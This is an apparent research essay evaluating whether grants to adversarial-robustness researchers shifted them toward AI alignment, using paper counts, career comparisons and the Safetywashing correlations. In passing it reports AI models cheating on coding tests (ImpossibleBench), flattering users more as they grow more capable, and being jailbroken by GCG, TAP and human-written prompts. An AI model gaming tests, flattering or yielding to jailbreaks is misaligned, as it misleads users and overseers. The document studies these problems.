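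2. "Here are your papers from the year before the award and from last year. What percentage of your research time in each year went to each of the problems described below?"
3. "Imagine that the funder had turned you down. What percentage of your time would have gone to each of these problems last year, and who would have paid for the work?"
4. "Whom did the grant support, and what does each of them do now, including anyone who has left research?"

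The first question should come before any mention of the grant, so that a respondent who names the funder does so unprompted. The papers in the second question help respondents remember. The problems should be described in plain words, such as "models that flatter their users", because a respondent who sees the word "alignment" may tick it out of loyalty. The fourth question would help the evaluators find people who had left and ask them the same questions.

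The third question is about how much time researchers would have spent on alignment without the grant. Suppose a professor says that alignment took 10% of her time before the grant and 40% last year, but would have taken 30% last year without it. Her time on alignment rose by 30 percentage points, and she credits the grant with 10 of them. In the second half of the question, she has to say where else the money would have come from, which makes it harder to credit the grant out of politeness. If she names another sponsor who would have paid for the same student to do the same project, her estimate of 10 points is probably too high.

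Evaluators could ask rejected applicants what they would have worked on with the money. If grantees say the grant added 10 points and similar rejected applicants say it would have added nothing, the grantees may be giving the funder too much credit. Or the rejected applicants may be unable to imagine how a few years among safety researchers would have changed them.

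## Would these researchers have moved without the grants?

Most of these researchers would probably have moved without the grants. Robustness researchers with no known grant from a safety philanthropy turned to language models in the same years as the grantees, and often to the same problems. The comparison is rough because it involves few people, some of whom worked with grantees. But it fits two explanations in which the grants had little effect: the funders chose people who were already open to safety, and the whole field moved once language models became widely used.

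### People who were already open to safety

Dawn Song had co-written a paper on teaching models human values the year before her grant, so the grant can't have caused her interest in the subject. Most of the fellows who now clearly work on alignment had already named safety or alignment as an interest when they won the award.

The twelve researchers who accepted the grants were probably already more open to the funder's concerns than their colleagues, whatever effect the money then had on them. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal, told the news site Transformer that until recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" (*The perils of AI safety's insularity*). Naomi Saphra, who studies interpretability at Harvard, likened their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". A professor who felt that way in 2021 could have turned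 down $110,000 a year without much hardship.

This kind of selection can stay hidden for years. Suppose that 60% of funded researchers are open to alignment, against 30% of the others, and that the grants have no effect. Before language models take off, nobody in either group publishes on alignment. Afterwards, 70% of the open researchers take it up, and so do 20% of the rest, which comes to 50% of the funded group and 35% of the others. A difference-in-differences calculation would wrongly attribute the 15-point gap to the grants, and the error would not be detectable from the two groups' earlier records, which are identical.

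The bias could also run the other way. If Open Philanthropy had sought out skeptics to persuade them, its grantees would have started out less open to alignment than their colleagues, and the same calculation would hide a real effect. The grant descriptions don't suggest this, but they are too short to rule it out.

### How much did safety research grow?

One count of AI safety papers on arXiv, the server where most machine learning papers first appear, rose from 351 in 2021 to 427 in 2022, 890 in 2023, 2,191 in 2024 and 3,813 in 2025. It includes papers whose title or abstract contains at least one of a list of phrases specific to AI safety, with each paper counted once, in the year it was submitted. The annual total grew almost 11-fold in four years, and hardly any of that growth came before 2023.

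Many papers belong to several topics, so we used a single search to count each paper once. Searching for each topic separately and adding up the results would count a paper on interpreting a safety-trained chatbot two or three times. Vague terms also inflate the total. The word "interpretability" alone brings in papers from all over machine learning, and replacing it with narrower terms cuts the total severalfold. Papers on training models with human feedback rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, largely because a technique that safety researchers had helped to develop became the ordinary way to build a chatbot.

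Even the more careful count probably overstates how much the research grew, because a keyword search finds only papers that use the keywords. If 40% of real safety papers contained one of the phrases in 2021 and 80% did in 2025, the spread of the phrases alone would double the count, and the research itself would have grown by a factor of about 5.4. Machine learning as a whole was also expanding. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* put safety research at only about 2% of AI research, even though safety research was growing rapidly.

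*Safety Research & Resources*, a wiki page that relies on someone else's survey, reports that organizations describing their work as AI safety had about 400 full-time researchers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Their research staff grew less than threefold, while the number of papers grew ninefold. Some of these organizations may have started to publish more, but much of the gap presumably comes from people at universities and ordinary company laboratories who took up safety problems or began calling their existing work safety research.

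These researchers had an obvious reason to move toward alignment, because research on large language models was growing quickly. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports that the number of English-language articles on the subject grew 886% between 2019 and 2024, with more than 130,000 published over the period. Robustness researchers would have noticed this growth even if they had never heard of Open Philanthropy.

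### Robustness research turns to language models

All twelve of the 2021 grantees worked in the United States or Germany. Among the ten countries that publish most on adversarial machine learning, output fell only in these two between 2019 and 2024, by 9% in the United States and 13% in Germany, according to ETO's *Adversarial machine learning*. American output on AI safety in general rose 66% over the same years, according to ETO's *AI safety*. A dozen grantees can't have caused this, since Americans published more than 6,000 adversarial articles in those six years.

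These figures are what one would expect if American researchers were leaving the older robustness problems for other safety subjects. But they count articles and don't track individual researchers. The two categories also overlap, because ETO's broad definition of safety includes adversarial examples. Chinese output on the older problems doubled, so the subject wasn't declining everywhere.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) write in *Position*, a paper that appeared at the ICML conference in 2026, that their field, robustness research, has shifted from simple classifiers to large language models. They are unhappy with the change. In the older problem, an attacker could typically change each pixel by no more than 8 steps on a scale of 255, and an attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Researchers failed to solve even this "toy" problem in a decade, and Rando and colleagues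 think the new problems are harder to define, solve and evaluate.

The main difficulty is that there is no natural limit on what an attacker can type into a chatbot. Researchers attacking image classifiers had to require that the altered picture look the same, because replacing a photo of a cat with a photo of a dog changes the correct answer too. But instructions for making a bomb are dangerous whatever the user typed to get them, so an attacker may use role play, gibberish or a very long conversation. There is also no agreed test of success. Researchers used to search the reply for certain phrases, and now they usually ask another language model whether the reply is harmful.

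Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) reached similar conclusions independently in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. They define "adversarial alignment" as a model's ability to keep to its intended objective when someone alters the input. They argue that alignment and robustness are inherently entangled here, because judging whether an attack has worked requires first deciding how the model should behave.

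This matters for judging the grants. The coding rule moved a researcher from "robustness" to "both" if she switched from doctored pictures to jailbreaks (inputs that get a chatbot to ignore its safeguards), even though she may only have followed the technology. All five 2021 grantees who count as having moved under the broad definition could have done the same.

Citations show how quickly the new subject became attractive. Konrad Rieck's *Influential Security Papers* ranks computer security papers by citations, adjusted for each paper's age. By mid-2025, a 2024 study of jailbreaks shared online ranked first, and another 2024 paper on jailbreaking ranked third. Second place went to the 2017 paper in which Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner described a stronger way to attack image classifiers.

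Alignment researchers were also moving toward robustness. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the nonprofit FAR AI argued, as Hendrycks and colleagues had, that weaknesses in robustness would undermine many plans for alignment. It estimated a 20% chance that anyone would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms the world. FAR AI preferred to look for alignment methods that could tolerate these weaknesses, partly because robustness already had so much attention from others. Some robustness experts may therefore have ended up closer to alignment research without changing what they worked on.

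### Jobs, public money and respectability

Companies gave robustness researchers a strong reason to move that had nothing to do with grants. The average doctoral stipend in computer science is about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. Krueger told the site that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the best models. Four of the 2021 grantees have held positions at OpenAI, and Javier Rando and Carlini, two of the four people who wrote the ICML paper, were at Anthropic.

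Investors also became interested, and by then a robustness expert could make a career, and possibly a fortune, protecting chatbots. Gray Swan AI, which Zico Kolter founded with his former student Andy Zou, has raised $40 million, about 120 times the size of Kolter's 2021 grant.

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes and programs a little later, from 2023 on, with about $159 million in Britain and $36.5 million in Canada. The US National Science Foundation started a $20 million program for safe machine learning, to which Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million. Most of these sums are announced budgets, and only part of the money was for university laboratories. Robustness researchers had begun to publish on jailbreaks by the middle of 2023, so the new programs are very unlikely to have started the shift, though they may well have kept it going. A grantee who still worked on safety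 in 2025 had several possible sponsors, so her staying in the field is weak evidence of the 2021 grant's effect.

Alignment also became respectable, and a doctoral student who took it up in 2025 was joining many others. Saphra calls safety research a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments, and Transformer reports that applications to the MATS training program grew roughly twentyfold in three years. Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder, but the article is not promotional, since it criticizes the funder's own circle for being too closed.

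Philanthropists can claim some credit for the field's move toward alignment. They paid for much of alignment research before governments and investors were interested, and they pay for much of MATS. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, five years before the company released ChatGPT. That the field moved anyway is therefore a good argument against crediting the robustness grants, but a much weaker one against crediting safety philanthropy as a whole.

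### Seven researchers with no known grant

Comparison cases chosen from memory tend to be people with memorable careers, so the cases here come from a public ranking that someone else compiled for another purpose. *Top-100 Security Papers* ranks papers from the main computer security conferences by citations as of 2024. Its top 75 include six papers on adversarial examples published between 2014 and 2019. Their first and last authors are Carlini, Wagner, Nicolas Papernot, Ananthram Swami, Weilin Xu, Yanjun Qi, Mahmood Sharif and Michael Reiter. Wagner received one of the 2021 grants, which leaves seven people for comparison.

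None of the seven appears among the 2015 projects, the 41 fellows or the 2021 robustness grantees. They may still have received money from safety donors, because a small gift, a shared grant or a student's fellowship could easily go unnoticed. Two have other links to safety funding. Papernot co-directs the research program of Canada's AI safety institute, but the institute is publicly funded and he took the role after he had started publishing on chatbots. MATS's *Nicholas Carlini* lists Carlini as a mentor in a program that safety donors support.

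This table uses the same definitions as the grantee table and also relies on each person's better-known papers. Carlini's job is listed as of spring 2026. The other jobs are the latest widely known and may have changed.

| Researcher | Robustness work, 2014–2019 | Later work | Latest known post | Broad | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini | Attacks on image classifiers | Attacks on language models, cheating by coding models | Anthropic | Yes | Yes |
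| Papernot | Attacks and a defense | Privacy, limits of chatbot safeguards | University of Toronto | Yes | No |
| Sharif | Glasses that fool face recognition | How jailbreaks work | Tel Aviv University | Yes | No |
| Qi | Detecting adversarial examples | Attacks on text models | Amazon | Doubtful | No |
| Xu | Detecting adversarial examples | Robustness of image models | Intel | No | No |
| Reiter | Glasses that fool face recognition | Computer security, auditing of training data | Duke University | No | No |
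| Swami | Attacks and a defense | Networks and machine learning | US Army's research laboratory | No | No |

Carlini moved furthest. In *Career Update* (2025), he explained why he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic after seven years. He wrote that DeepMind's leadership had made it harder to publish research on security flaws, and he thought he could do the most good at a company that trains large models, where he might influence their design before release. He also believed that people at Anthropic shared his safety concerns. He had considered starting a security nonprofit and had several potential funders for it, whom he didn't name. He didn't mention any grant as a reason for his interest in safety.

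Carlini planned to stay at Anthropic for a year. In spring 2026, the software developer Simon Willison still described him as working there, and Carlini was using AI to find security flaws in software. His publications from October 2025, listed in *Nicholas Carlini*, include attacks on defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection, which count as both robustness and alignment. One of them, *ImpossibleBench*, meets the narrow definition. It gives models programming tasks in which the tests contradict the written instructions, so a model that passes must have cheated. Not all of his work at Anthropic is about safety. In February 2026, as Willison noted, Carlini had a team of AI agents write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, to demonstrate what the models could do.

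Papernot had left Google for a professorship in Toronto in the fall of 2019, according to Applied ML Days' *Nicolas Papernot*. In 2023 he co-wrote a paper arguing that no filter on a chatbot's replies can be fully reliable, because a user can break a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and combine the answers. Sharif has studied why certain strings of characters defeat a chatbot's safeguards. Papernot's paper and Sharif's research are both about misuse, like most of the grantees' work on language models.

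By the broad definition, three of the seven moved (43%), compared with five of the 11 grantees of 2021 (45%). By the narrow definition, one of the seven moved, compared with three of the 11 grantees. One of those three, Song, already had a qualifying paper before her grant. Without her, the grantees' figure is two of 10.

The groups are so small that the true difference behind the 2.6 points in the broad figures could easily be anything from −44 to +50 points. A single overlooked paper can also change the result. Ludwig Schmidt, whose best-known work since his grant is on training data, co-authored a 2023 study with Carlini on how doctored images can make a chatbot misbehave. Counting that study would raise the grantees' figure to six of 11, or 55%. So the comparison can't rule out that the grants had an effect, though it does show that plenty of movement happened without them.

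The choice of security conferences also matters, because people who publish there are used to thinking about misuse and may have found jailbreaks a more natural subject than a typical machine learning professor would. Counting only first and last authors also excludes some founders of the subject, including Ian Goodfellow, a middle author of one of the six papers. According to the encyclopedia entry *Ian Goodfellow*, he left Google in 2025 and was helping to found a company by July 2026. He has no well-known recent alignment papers, so adding him would probably lower the unfunded group's rate.

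Carlini and Wagner, who wrote the most-cited paper in the ranking together, are the closest match. Wagner was Carlini's doctoral adviser. Open Philanthropy funded Wagner in 2021 and is not known to have funded Carlini. Both now work on attacks against language models, but of the two, Carlini has the paper on alignment in the narrow sense.

### Did grantees influence the others?

A defender of the grants could object that the grants also affected the seven. If a grant moves a professor toward alignment and she then persuades an unfunded colleague, the colleague's move makes the grant look less effective. Suppose the grants raised the grantees' topic share by 20 points and, through them, raised the comparison group's by 10. The comparison would show an effect of only 10 points.

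Researchers without grants had enough connections to grantees that the grants could have influenced them indirectly. Aditi Raghunathan, a former fellow and later a grantee, co-wrote *ImpossibleBench*, Carlini's clearest alignment paper, which also strengthens the case that she has moved toward alignment. In 2023 Carlini wrote papers with both Kolter and Schmidt while their grants were running. Sharif studied the kind of character strings that Kolter's group had made famous. ML Anthology's *Goodfellow, Ian* lists a paper by Goodfellow and Alexey Kurakin of Google with Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang, all three of whom have had safety grants. Researchers in this field collaborate so widely that a prominent one with no ties to any grantee would be hard to find.

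If grantees drew unfunded researchers toward alignment, the researchers close to them should have moved further than the rest, and should have moved after the contact. Carlini has the most ties to grantees and moved the most, but the order of events fits less well. He finished his doctorate with Wagner in 2018, three years before Wagner's grant. By the end of 2020, before any of the 2021 grants began, he was showing how to extract private training data from language models. He may have drawn Kolter and Schmidt toward language models at least as much as they drew him toward safety.

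Open Philanthropy funded few robustness researchers in China, but Chinese output on safety grew 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States, according to ETO. Indian output grew nearly sixteenfold from a small base. Much of the increase reflects the growth of AI research in both countries, and researchers there read American papers, so the grantees could still have influenced them. But if safety research had depended mainly on personal contact with funded Americans, one would expect it to have grown fastest near them.

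The objection also depends on the grants having changed what the grantees did, because one researcher's influence on another can only spread an effect the money already had. Sharif's study was partly influenced by the 2023 paper on attacking chatbots that Kolter co-wrote with Zou. If Kolter would have written that paper without Open Philanthropy's money, the grant can't be credited with either paper.

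Workshops are an exception, because they could have changed unfunded researchers' views directly. The 2021 ICLR workshop, for example, was open to people with and without grants. One could compare the later papers of unfunded people who submitted to it with those of similar people who submitted to other workshops that year. This wouldn't eliminate selection bias, because people choose their workshops, but it would examine researchers whom the workshop could have influenced without a grant.

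### Before and after ChatGPT

If the grants alone were enough to move researchers to alignment, some grantees should have turned to it before November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Several had changed subject by then, but not to alignment. Aleksander Madry and Schmidt had turned to training data, and Dimitris Tsipras to how language models learn from prompts.

Apart from Song, no 2021 grantee has a well-known alignment paper from before ChatGPT's release. Shibani Santurkar comes closest. Her comparison of language models' opinions with those of the American public came out in March 2023, and a study of that size takes months, so she and her colleagues may have begun it before the release. It is doubtful, though, that the study counts as alignment. Kolter's work on jailbreaks, Wagner's on prompt injection, Cihang Xie's on refusals and Madry's on models that cheat all came after the release.

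This is weaker evidence against the grants than it seems. A grant's first papers take time to appear, so any effect of the grants would have shown up in about the same year as ChatGPT's. Academic interest in language models also predates ChatGPT. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, and Liang's comparison of 30 models came out two weeks before ChatGPT did.

The older grants allow a cleaner test because they had ended by 2018. Thomas Dietterich, Liang and Stefano Ermon each had several years to turn to alignment before chatbots became popular. Dietterich never did. Ermon's one famous alignment paper dates from 2023. Liang's work on learning from people's preferences is from the same year, when Open Philanthropy was already paying him to study alignment. If a robustness grant were enough to move a professor into alignment, at least one of them should have moved sooner.

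Among the fellows, Ethan Perez did move sooner. In February 2022 he and colleagues at DeepMind published a way to use one language model to find questions that make another give harmful answers. His larger study of flattery and other behavior in language models came out less than three weeks after ChatGPT, so his team must have done nearly all the work before the release. He hadn't mentioned safety in his 2020 biography. The fellowship may have influenced him, but he was already interested in training models to answer questions that people can't, and language models had just become good enough to make that a practical problem.

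## Did the money build lasting safety work or subsidize ordinary machine learning?

Even if most grantees would have moved toward safety without the money, the grants may have helped some of them stay in the field and start organizations. Four of the 11 grantees from 2021 in the earlier table kept publishing on alignment or the misuse of language models after their first grants ended. Zico Kolter chairs a committee that can delay OpenAI's releases. Former fellows run the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and a university-style research group on alignment. An organization can keep hiring long after a doctoral stipend ends, so a few founders could justify the whole fellowship even if everyone else had moved to unrelated research.

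These researchers are clearly committed to safety, but the grants may have done little to cause it. Dan Hendrycks and Adam Gleave had chosen safety before they became fellows, and Kolter would probably have joined OpenAI's board without his grant. The best evidence of commitment would be someone who stayed in alignment after losing safety funding, but it is hard to find anyone whose safety funding stopped. Aditi Raghunathan got two more grants from Open Philanthropy after her fellowship, Kolter found another safety funder, and alignment has only become easier to fund since 2021.

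The grants may also have made alignment more respectable, but they can't have changed many minds quickly, because David Krueger said several years after the 2021 grants that academics had dismissed it "until quite recently." ChatGPT and Geoffrey Hinton's public warnings reached far more professors than the funder's online list of grants did.

### When a grant frees other money

The grants may have subsidized ordinary machine learning by replacing money that professors already planned to spend on robustness research. For example, a professor with $400,000 a year might plan to spend $110,000 of it on a student who studies adversarial examples. If a safety funder pays for that student instead, the professor can spend the $110,000 on another student, who works on faster image search. The robustness paper would accurately acknowledge the safety funder, but the grant would in effect have paid for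 the work on image search.

Economists call money fungible when its owner can switch it between uses in this way. Professors can't always switch public grants, which often come with restrictions. A new professor with no other money has nothing to switch, so the problem is less serious for Cihang Xie's first laboratory than for Aleksander Madry's large one. When Open Philanthropy later paid the salaries and other costs of two of Xie's students, it may well have added two people to the field.

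The fellowship ran a greater risk of subsidizing work that would have happened anyway, because students who already had funding could apply. If a university had already promised a student her stipend, the fellowship mostly saved the university or her adviser money. She might still have gained some freedom from her adviser's projects, which could matter a good deal to someone choosing a thesis topic.

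Critics can also point to recipients who made AI more capable. Noam Brown helped create OpenAI's first reasoning model, Aidan Gomez co-founded a company that sells language models, and Ludwig Schmidt assembled huge public collections of training data. But if Jesse Mu would have gone to Anthropic without the fellowship, as a skeptic might argue, then Brown would presumably have gone to OpenAI without it too, since his poker program had already beaten professionals when he became a fellow. A fair assessment should leave out both men or explain why the money mattered for only one.

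### The Safetywashing study

A subtler objection is that safety research may be ordinary machine learning under another name. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warned of "capabilities externalities", gains in general ability that are a side effect of safety work, and asked researchers to show that their work improves the balance between safety and capabilities. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), named for the practice of presenting better capabilities as progress on safety, turned this idea into a measurement. If models do better on a safety test simply because they are bigger, companies will raise the scores anyway, without philanthropic grants to academics.

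Ren and colleagues first gave each language model a single score for general capability. They collected its results on 12 ordinary tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, and rescaled each test so that the average was 0 and the variance 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is

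C_i = Σ_j (w_j × z_ij)

where z_ij is the model's rescaled result on test j and w_j is that test's weight. For the 26 chat models in the main comparison, this one number captured about 71% of the variation in all the results.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by their results on a safety test, with the safest first, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the rankings. When there are no ties, this is

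ρ = 1 − 6 Σ_i d_i² / (n(n² − 1))

where d_i is the difference between model i's two ranks and n is the number of models. The result is 100% if the more capable model is always the safer one, 0 if the rankings have nothing to do with each other, and −100% if the more capable model is always less safe. Ren and colleagues called anything below 40% low. For comparison, pairs of ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5%, so a safety test that scores as high as that is hard to tell apart from a test of general ability.

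For image classifiers, they used accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark as the measure of capability. The results for robustness fell into two very different groups:

| Test | What the model faces | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-A | Unaltered photographs that classifiers find hard | 97.9% |
| ANLI | Reasoning questions that people wrote to fool older models | 81.5% |
| AdvGLUE | Typos, paraphrases and irrelevant sentences | 65.5% |
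| AdvGLUE++ | Stronger attacks that change words | 45.8% |
| GCG | Computed strings of text that defeat refusals | −28.4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Prompts that people wrote to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| PGD | Calculated changes to the pixels of a picture | −41.8% |
| TAP | Jailbreaks that another language model writes | −42.8% |

Better models make fewer mistakes on odd photographs and clumsy sentences, but they don't seem to be better at resisting attacks calculated to fool them. Among 63 adversarially trained image classifiers, the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool with calculated changes to pixels.

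This supports the case for the 2021 grants, because most of the grantees were experts on attacks of this kind, a problem that making models bigger wasn't going to solve. Madry, Schmidt and Dimitris Tsipras used PGD in their 2017 paper on adversarial training, and GCG comes from the 2023 paper by Kolter and his colleagues. Schmidt's later work on unfamiliar pictures is closer to the top of the table, which fits his finding that varied training data makes models more robust.

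The results for alignment are a bigger problem for a count of researchers who switched fields. Two standard tests of how well chatbots satisfy people's preferences had correlations with capability of 78.7% and 62.1%. For the test from the 2020 paper on human values that Dawn Song co-wrote, the correlation was 82.2%. By this measure, a professor who stopped studying pixel attacks to make chatbots more pleasing to users would have moved closer to ordinary product development, even though coders would classify the change as a move into alignment. Scores for avoiding flattery had a correlation of −66.8%. More capable models flattered users more, so somebody has to work on that problem deliberately.

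Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety tests largely track general capability. This finding counted against their group's own work, since Hendrycks, a former fellow and the study's senior author, had led the 2020 paper whose test did so badly.

### What the correlations leave out

The study examines whether better models would have solved a problem anyway. A funder also needs to know whether other researchers would have worked on it anyway, and for adversarial examples they did, in thousands of papers. Research on a problem that bigger models wouldn't solve can still be easy to replace with another professor's work.

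Ren and colleagues also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a safety test good. A test of whether a chatbot avoids the letter Q would probably have one too. Some of the negative correlations for jailbreaks may come from models too weak to be dangerous. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which people may judge less safe than GPT-2 because only GPT-5 could help design a weapon. A chatbot that agrees to explain how to make a poison and then writes nonsense may pass a safety test without having any safeguards.

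Ren and colleagues name grant applications as one of three sources of safetywashing, along with companies' public relations and the habit of treating anything by a famous safety researcher as safety work. Researchers may relabel advances in capability as safety work to appeal to grantmakers, but the study doesn't estimate how often this happens.

### Are newer models more robust?

The 2024 figures describe models that are now old. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared knowledge with resistance to jailbreaks in newer ones. Across 21 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, the correlation was only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Expanding the set to 41 models raised it to 0.34, with an uncertainty range from 0.03 to 0.60, though the rise itself could be due to chance. Models from different developers often had similar knowledge but quite different safety scores.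 This suggests that developers' choices about safety matter, but the comparison included only a few models from each developer.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on AI agents, offers similar evidence. It reports that training aimed specifically at safety reduced agents' vulnerability more than growth in general capability would predict.

Reasoning models are somewhat different, because a model that thinks for longer can notice that something is wrong with a request. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025), 40 people tried to break the safeguards of OpenAI's o1-preview at five levels of thinking time, without knowing which level they faced. The model was clearly weakest at the lowest level. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in smaller, freely available models.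 But it also found that if an attacker could access the intermediate reasoning, more reasoning consistently made the models less robust.

Two studies from the fall of 2026 tested agents that act on a user's behalf. *CAVEAT* (2026) put them in an online shop that steered them away from the best purchase for the user. GPT-5.6-Sol made the best purchase 51.7% of the time with little reasoning and 90.0% with a lot. Smaller models of the same generation did much worse with little reasoning. *AgentPerturb* (2026) gave ten leading models tasks with missing, wrong or redundant information. The more capable models tended to lose less of their performance, but with only ten models the trend could easily have been chance. On one set of tasks, one model lost more than ten times as much as another with almost the same capability score.

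Companies now get some robustness as a by-product of making models reason, which weakens the case for paying academics to work on the kinds of robustness that improve anyway. This also complicates the complaint about Brown, since the reasoning models he helped create are harder to trick when they reason for longer. However, a more capable model can do more harm when an attack succeeds.

### Was robustness itself the goal?

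Perhaps robustness researchers did not need to move toward alignment. If Open Philanthropy meant its grant descriptions literally, Matthias Hein did what his funder wanted by staying in robustness. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) set out a definition that would support this reading. Under this "Safety Conception", a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. They argue that this simple account clashes with how many safety researchers and organizations talk about their field.

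The definition depends on the researcher's aim, so it could include one paper and exclude an identical one. A defense against doctored road signs is safety research if its inventor wants to prevent crashes, but perhaps not if she only wants to beat a rival's score. Most people would say the first inventor works on safety, whether or not she has ever thought about superintelligence.

This view fits the professors' grants better than the fellowship. Open Philanthropy gave prospective fellows a list of suggested topics "centered around 'AI alignment'". It strongly expected them to find relevant work very different from the papers it listed, but the list is still good evidence of what it hoped fellows would read about.

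If the goal was to make AI systems more robust, the research has a mixed record. Hein, Wieland Brendel and David Wagner exposed many defenses that didn't work, but nobody has solved even the simplest version of the problem. The grants may still have helped by keeping attack experts at universities until their skills were needed for chatbots.

Still, the grants may have paid for work that would have happened anyway. At $110,000 for a student or postdoc for a year, the $5.4 million granted in 2021 paid for about 49 years of work. If each person wrote two papers a year, they would have produced roughly 100 papers, compared with more than 6,000 American articles on adversarial machine learning between 2019 and 2024. The grants would have changed the field much only if those 100 papers were unusually good or unusually unlikely to appear without the money.

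### Can a funder have too much influence?

Some critics worry less about wasted money than about what philanthropists get for it. Shazeda Ahmed studied the culture of AI safety with Klaudia Jaźwińska, Amy Winecoff, Archana Ahlawat and Mona Wang, her colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. They describe a community that sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. Its members now work across companies, universities and policy organizations, so people keep hearing its views on AI. Ahmed and her colleagues think outsiders can't properly evaluate those views without understanding a culture that "fuses their moral convictions and knowledge claims".

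Open Philanthropy might see much of this as success, since it wanted a community of researchers who would carry its concerns into other institutions. Critics have a reasonable worry that a community can come to agree because its members read the same forums and depend on the same donors. But that doesn't show that the beliefs are wrong, and people in most academic fields also train, review and hire one another. The robustness grants are an odd example of a closed culture too, because they went to university researchers who had their own reputations and were free to disagree.

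*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) gives a more concrete example of money and enthusiasm changing an academic field. Language researchers had been looking inside neural networks since at least 2016. In 2020 Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for his own work on image models, to distinguish it from methods that highlight the important pixels in a picture. His approach was new for images, but when he and others turned to language models, they joined a field that already had its own workshops, methods and arguments.

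Many of the newcomers came from outside the field, often because they feared that AI could be an existential risk. They published on forums and sometimes rediscovered results that academics had printed years before. The academics complained, and then many of them adopted the new label. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain why in three short sentences: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." (The pizza came from student societies that discussed existential risk over dinner.)

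They note that charities linked to effective altruism had given out millions of dollars for mechanistic interpretability. Some professors had kept their methods and renamed them, so a funder could easily have mistaken the spread of the term for the growth of a new field. The same could happen in robustness if enough students ask for a thesis on "alignment". A professor who needs good students may find it harder to refuse them than to refuse a grant of $110,000 a year.

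But Saphra and Wiegreffe also credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular and bringing energy and opportunities to it, and they want the two communities to work together. Saphra has since co-written a review of interpretability for AI safety, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), with people from both communities. Meanwhile, some safety researchers have also become critical of the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability. According to Transformer, Hendrycks, who had an Open Philanthropy fellowship, called it "misguided" and blamed it partly on grantmakers.

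Interpretability may also be a better test of lasting commitment than robustness. Saphra and Wiegreffe expected that, if the alignment community lost interest, some people and money would leave but others would carry on out of curiosity. Transformer reports that Google DeepMind has already pulled back from some of its interpretability work. If funders do the same, it should become easier to see which academics had taken up the field's problems rather than just its label.

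### How independent are academic grantees?

*What do AI safety experts believe about the big picture* reports interviews with 17 experts between March 2023 and February 2024. A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that most of them worked for leading AI companies or for Open Philanthropy, or were its close allies or grantees, and contrasted them with the researchers who wrote another paper. Someone replied that some of those researchers also had Open Philanthropy funding.

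The critic answered that funding is a matter of degree, ranging from a professor with an independent group who gets 5% of her money from Open Philanthropy to someone who gets nearly all of it there, works in the same office as the funder's staff and counts them as friends. The person who had replied conceded the point about academics. The interviewer had never claimed that the 17 interviewees were representative, and several of them had complained that the safety movement was too insular.

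Most of the 2021 professors were probably mostly independent of Open Philanthropy, since $110,000 a year is a small part of a large laboratory's budget. A fellow who relied on it for her stipend and tuition was much less independent, at least financially. A few meetings a year with people who share Open Philanthropy's concerns would add to its influence, as it intended.

The complaint that grants subsidized work researchers would have done anyway is in tension with the complaint that grants compromised their independence. A grant too small to change what a professor worked on was probably too small to compromise her judgment, while one large enough to shape a student's career may have done what the funder wanted and also made the student reluctant to criticize the funder. The hope of a much larger grant can influence people too. Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million into work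 on advanced AI since January 2024, according to Transformer, and a professor might think of that sum before publicly criticizing the organization.

### The price of one more alignment researcher

The fellowship cost about $8.7 million in total. (Open Philanthropy also gives a lower figure for the 2018 class, $1,135,000, which would bring the total to $8.6 million and make no difference here.) To judge whether it was good value, a funder needs to know how many alignment researchers it added:

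cost per additional researcher = C / (A − B)

C is the cost of the program, A is the number of fellows who do alignment work, and B is the number who would have done it without the fellowship. Take an invented outcome in which 15 of 40 fellows do alignment work:

| Would have done it anyway | Additional researchers | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | $0.58 million |
| 5 | 10 | $0.87 million |
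| 10 | 5 | $1.74 million |
| 14 | 1 | $8.7 million |
| 15 | 0 | No price, since the money added nobody |

The first row is surely wrong, because 15 of the real fellows had named safety or alignment as an interest before they received any money. It is still tempting to use, because it needs only a list of fellows and their jobs. Open Philanthropy's 2022 call paid an average of about $690,000 for each alignment project. The fellowship looks more than twice as expensive if 10 of the 15 invented fellows would have moved anyway. But some of the 2022 recipients would also have worked on alignment anyway, so the true cost of the call was higher than its average suggests.

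A funder that thinks every number from 10 to 14 is equally likely should expect three additional researchers, at $2.9 million each. Whether that is a good price depends on what they go on to do. One who founds a successful safety organization might be worth the whole $8.7 million, but even five would be expensive if each wrote a forgettable paper and left.

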